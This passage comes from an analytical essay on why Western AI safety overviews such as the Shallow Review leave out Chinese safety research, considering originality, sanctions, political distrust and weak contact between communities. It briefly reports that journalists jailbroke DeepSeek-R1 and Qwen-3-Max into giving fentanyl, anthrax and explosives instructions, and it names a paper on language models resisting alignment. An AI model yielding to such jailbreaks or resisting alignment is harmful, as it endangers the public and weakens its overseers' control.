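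Lack of originality is also a poor reason for leaving a paper out of an overview. A group that follows someone else's programme has no strong claim to its own agenda entry, but its papers should be unusually easy to list as outputs because the right heading already exists. The Shallow Review lists 57 red-teaming outputs, which can't all be new ideas. MD-Judge came out before WildGuard, so it can't have copied it, yet the 2024 edition lists only WildGuard.

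Peer reviewers have rated some of the Peking work highly. The machine-learning conference ICLR selected Safe RLHF for a spotlight in 2024, and other researchers have built later methods on it. ACL gave "Language Models Resist Alignment" one of its best-paper awards in 2025, within the period the 2025 Shallow Review covers, although the paper was older. The award doesn't make the paper's argument correct, and the paper's evidence on model size is still thin. But compilers who left it out for poor quality would be disagreeing with ACL, the main conference in the field.

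The Shanghai reports have had less outside scrutiny. The laboratory published SafeWork-R1 and its risk assessments itself, and some of its claims, such as the "safety aha moments", go beyond the evidence. Quality is therefore a more plausible reason for omitting SafeWork-R1 than for omitting Safe RLHF.

Concordia AI's attempt to measure quality is less useful than the prizes. It counted a group as a key safety group if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers in its database. Eight of the 11 groups that qualified, including those at Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a leading researcher with a best-paper award or nomination, or a place among the top 2 per cent of scientists in a subfield. BAAI was not among the eight. Concordia AI admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date. They also reflect earlier work that may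 have nothing to do with safety, and the ranking of scientists uses citations, so it isn't independent evidence of whether a group deserves to be cited more.

The 2024 edition mentions one Western list that includes a Chinese organisation. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, named a paper from ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. The paper was about "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge from a trained model. According to Concordia AI, though, the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant safety work were based in the United States. This is only one case, but it suggests that researchers' location may matter more than their employer's nationality.

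A blind comparison would be the best test of the originality argument. Reviewers could read pairs of papers on the same problem, one included in the Shallow Review and one Chinese paper it omitted, without seeing names or institutions. If they found the omitted papers just as original and sound, the argument would fail.

### Do sanctions or distrust keep the work out?

In March 2025, the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, so American exporters need a licence to send it goods, software or technology that the export rules cover. The rules do not cover published research, so an American compiler can read, describe and recommend a BAAI paper without a licence.

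A conference might still be more cautious than the law requires. In 2019, after the United States listed Huawei, the engineering association IEEE briefly barred Huawei's employees from reviewing its papers. A similar rule against BAAI's researchers could keep them out of some venues, and compilers who search those venues would then see less of their work. Anyone could still cite what BAAI had already published.

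The sanctions listing may have made some American researchers more nervous about Chinese institutions in general, but it came after the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Shallow Review, so it can't explain why neither included the test cases from its period. BAAI also leads none of the seven works.

Distrust of the Chinese state is a more serious possibility. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs a group that writes national standards for AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists an official from a Ministry of Public Security research institute among the group's vice-chairs. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that China increasingly builds political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI. In practice, such requirements can look like the tests for slander of the Communist Party on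 BAAI's evaluation platform. FLAMES, the Shanghai laboratory's Chinese-language test, covers Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness.

Someone compiling an overview could reasonably worry that a Chinese test rates models as "safe" partly for avoiding politically awkward subjects. That is a good reason to read the questions before using the test, but a weaker reason to ignore Safe RLHF, because the mathematics of limiting harm is the same whoever defines the harm. The worry has even less to do with the theory in "Language Models Resist Alignment".

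People who use the data also have more to lose from political bias than compilers, who risk very little by listing it. IBM and the Allen Institute both used BeaverTails, and if it contained hidden political rules, they would have measured their own classifiers against those rules and published misleading scores. If distrust were the main cause of the pattern, benchmark makers should be warier than compilers, but the evidence so far suggests they are less wary.

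Some critics base their distrust on Chinese companies' safety records. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how its staff used simple jailbreaks to get instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. The firm found published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by the time of release. The article gives no comparable figure for American companies.

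Both criticisms of the companies are fair, but they don't apply well to the three research groups, none of which is among the nine developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Alibaba and DeepSeek models for dangerous capabilities and published the results, a kind of disclosure the companies mostly fail to provide. A compiler who judged the laboratory by DeepSeek's record would be confusing an evaluator with a company whose models it tests.

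Campaigners have also criticised Western universities for working with Chinese laboratories. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced an investigation into about 3,000 papers that two state-backed laboratories had written with overseas researchers since 2020. The foundation describes the laboratories as part of China's surveillance apparatus. One of them is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, not the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory. The foundation is concerned about joint research and the public money behind it. Such campaigns may discourage Western researchers from working with Chinese colleagues, which would indirectly reduce citations.

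The Western overviews show little sign of a boycott. The 2025 Shallow Review lists a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhou helped steer the second Singapore Consensus. One could test for a subtler political bias by comparing papers from state-backed laboratories with similar papers from private Chinese companies. If overviews left out both equally often, distrust of state laboratories in particular could not explain the omissions.

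### Do the compilers and the researchers know each other?

Chinese researchers seem to follow Western safety work much more closely than Western researchers follow theirs. Labenz learned that one large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and writes a daily report on them. He found no English-language coverage of the launch at Tsinghua. He does not name the people he met, so nobody can check his anecdotes, and Anthropic sponsored the episode. But anyone can search for coverage of the launch, and the lack of it is striking for an event at one of China's best universities.

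Institutional differences probably contribute to this. Much of Western AI safety grew out of non-profits that depend on donors, so they have to explain in plain English what they hope to achieve and how. Compilers can easily turn those explanations into agenda entries. In China, similar research takes place mainly in universities, where professors need papers and state grants. They have little reason to write a general statement of their aims in English, and even less to post it on LessWrong.

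Funding rules weaken the incentive further. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety. A 2016 Chinese law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. A Peking University professor would therefore find it hard to accept a grant from an American donor who had read about their team in an overview. The Shallow Review was written partly to help funders, who have less use for an entry on a group they can't easily fund.

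Some Chinese researchers may also find the forums off-putting. Labenz asked a professor who has published widely on AI safety whether his colleagues read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about the near future of AI. The professor said they didn't, because it was "too political", and was surprised to hear that Americans discuss the probability of catastrophe over lunch. A researcher with this attitude could work on deception or self-replication for years without writing the kind of forum post that compilers notice.

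The separation is not complete. After publishing its first report on the field in 2023, Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan still cites none of the test cases. The briefing may have gone to policy staff who had no part in writing the plan, and a briefing in 2023 or early 2024 could not have covered the later papers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI co-wrote the organisation's 2026 report on Chinese safety research, and Bengio and colleagues list her as a contributor to the International AI Safety Report of the same year. The team behind the international report could therefore have asked someone who knew the Chinese literature very well.

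These contacts are mostly in policy circles and are unlikely to reach the people who compile technical overviews. The English papers are free to read, but a compiler with two hours for each entry will rarely work out a group's long-term aims from several papers.

Of the explanations considered here, lack of contact would be the easiest to test. The Peking team could post a short English account of its programme on the Alignment Forum, listing its aims, main papers and contacts, and ask the compilers to consider it for the next edition. If the team still received no entry while Western groups of similar size did, lack of contact would no longer be a good explanation. An entry would support this explanation, especially if the compilers had listed none of the same papers before.
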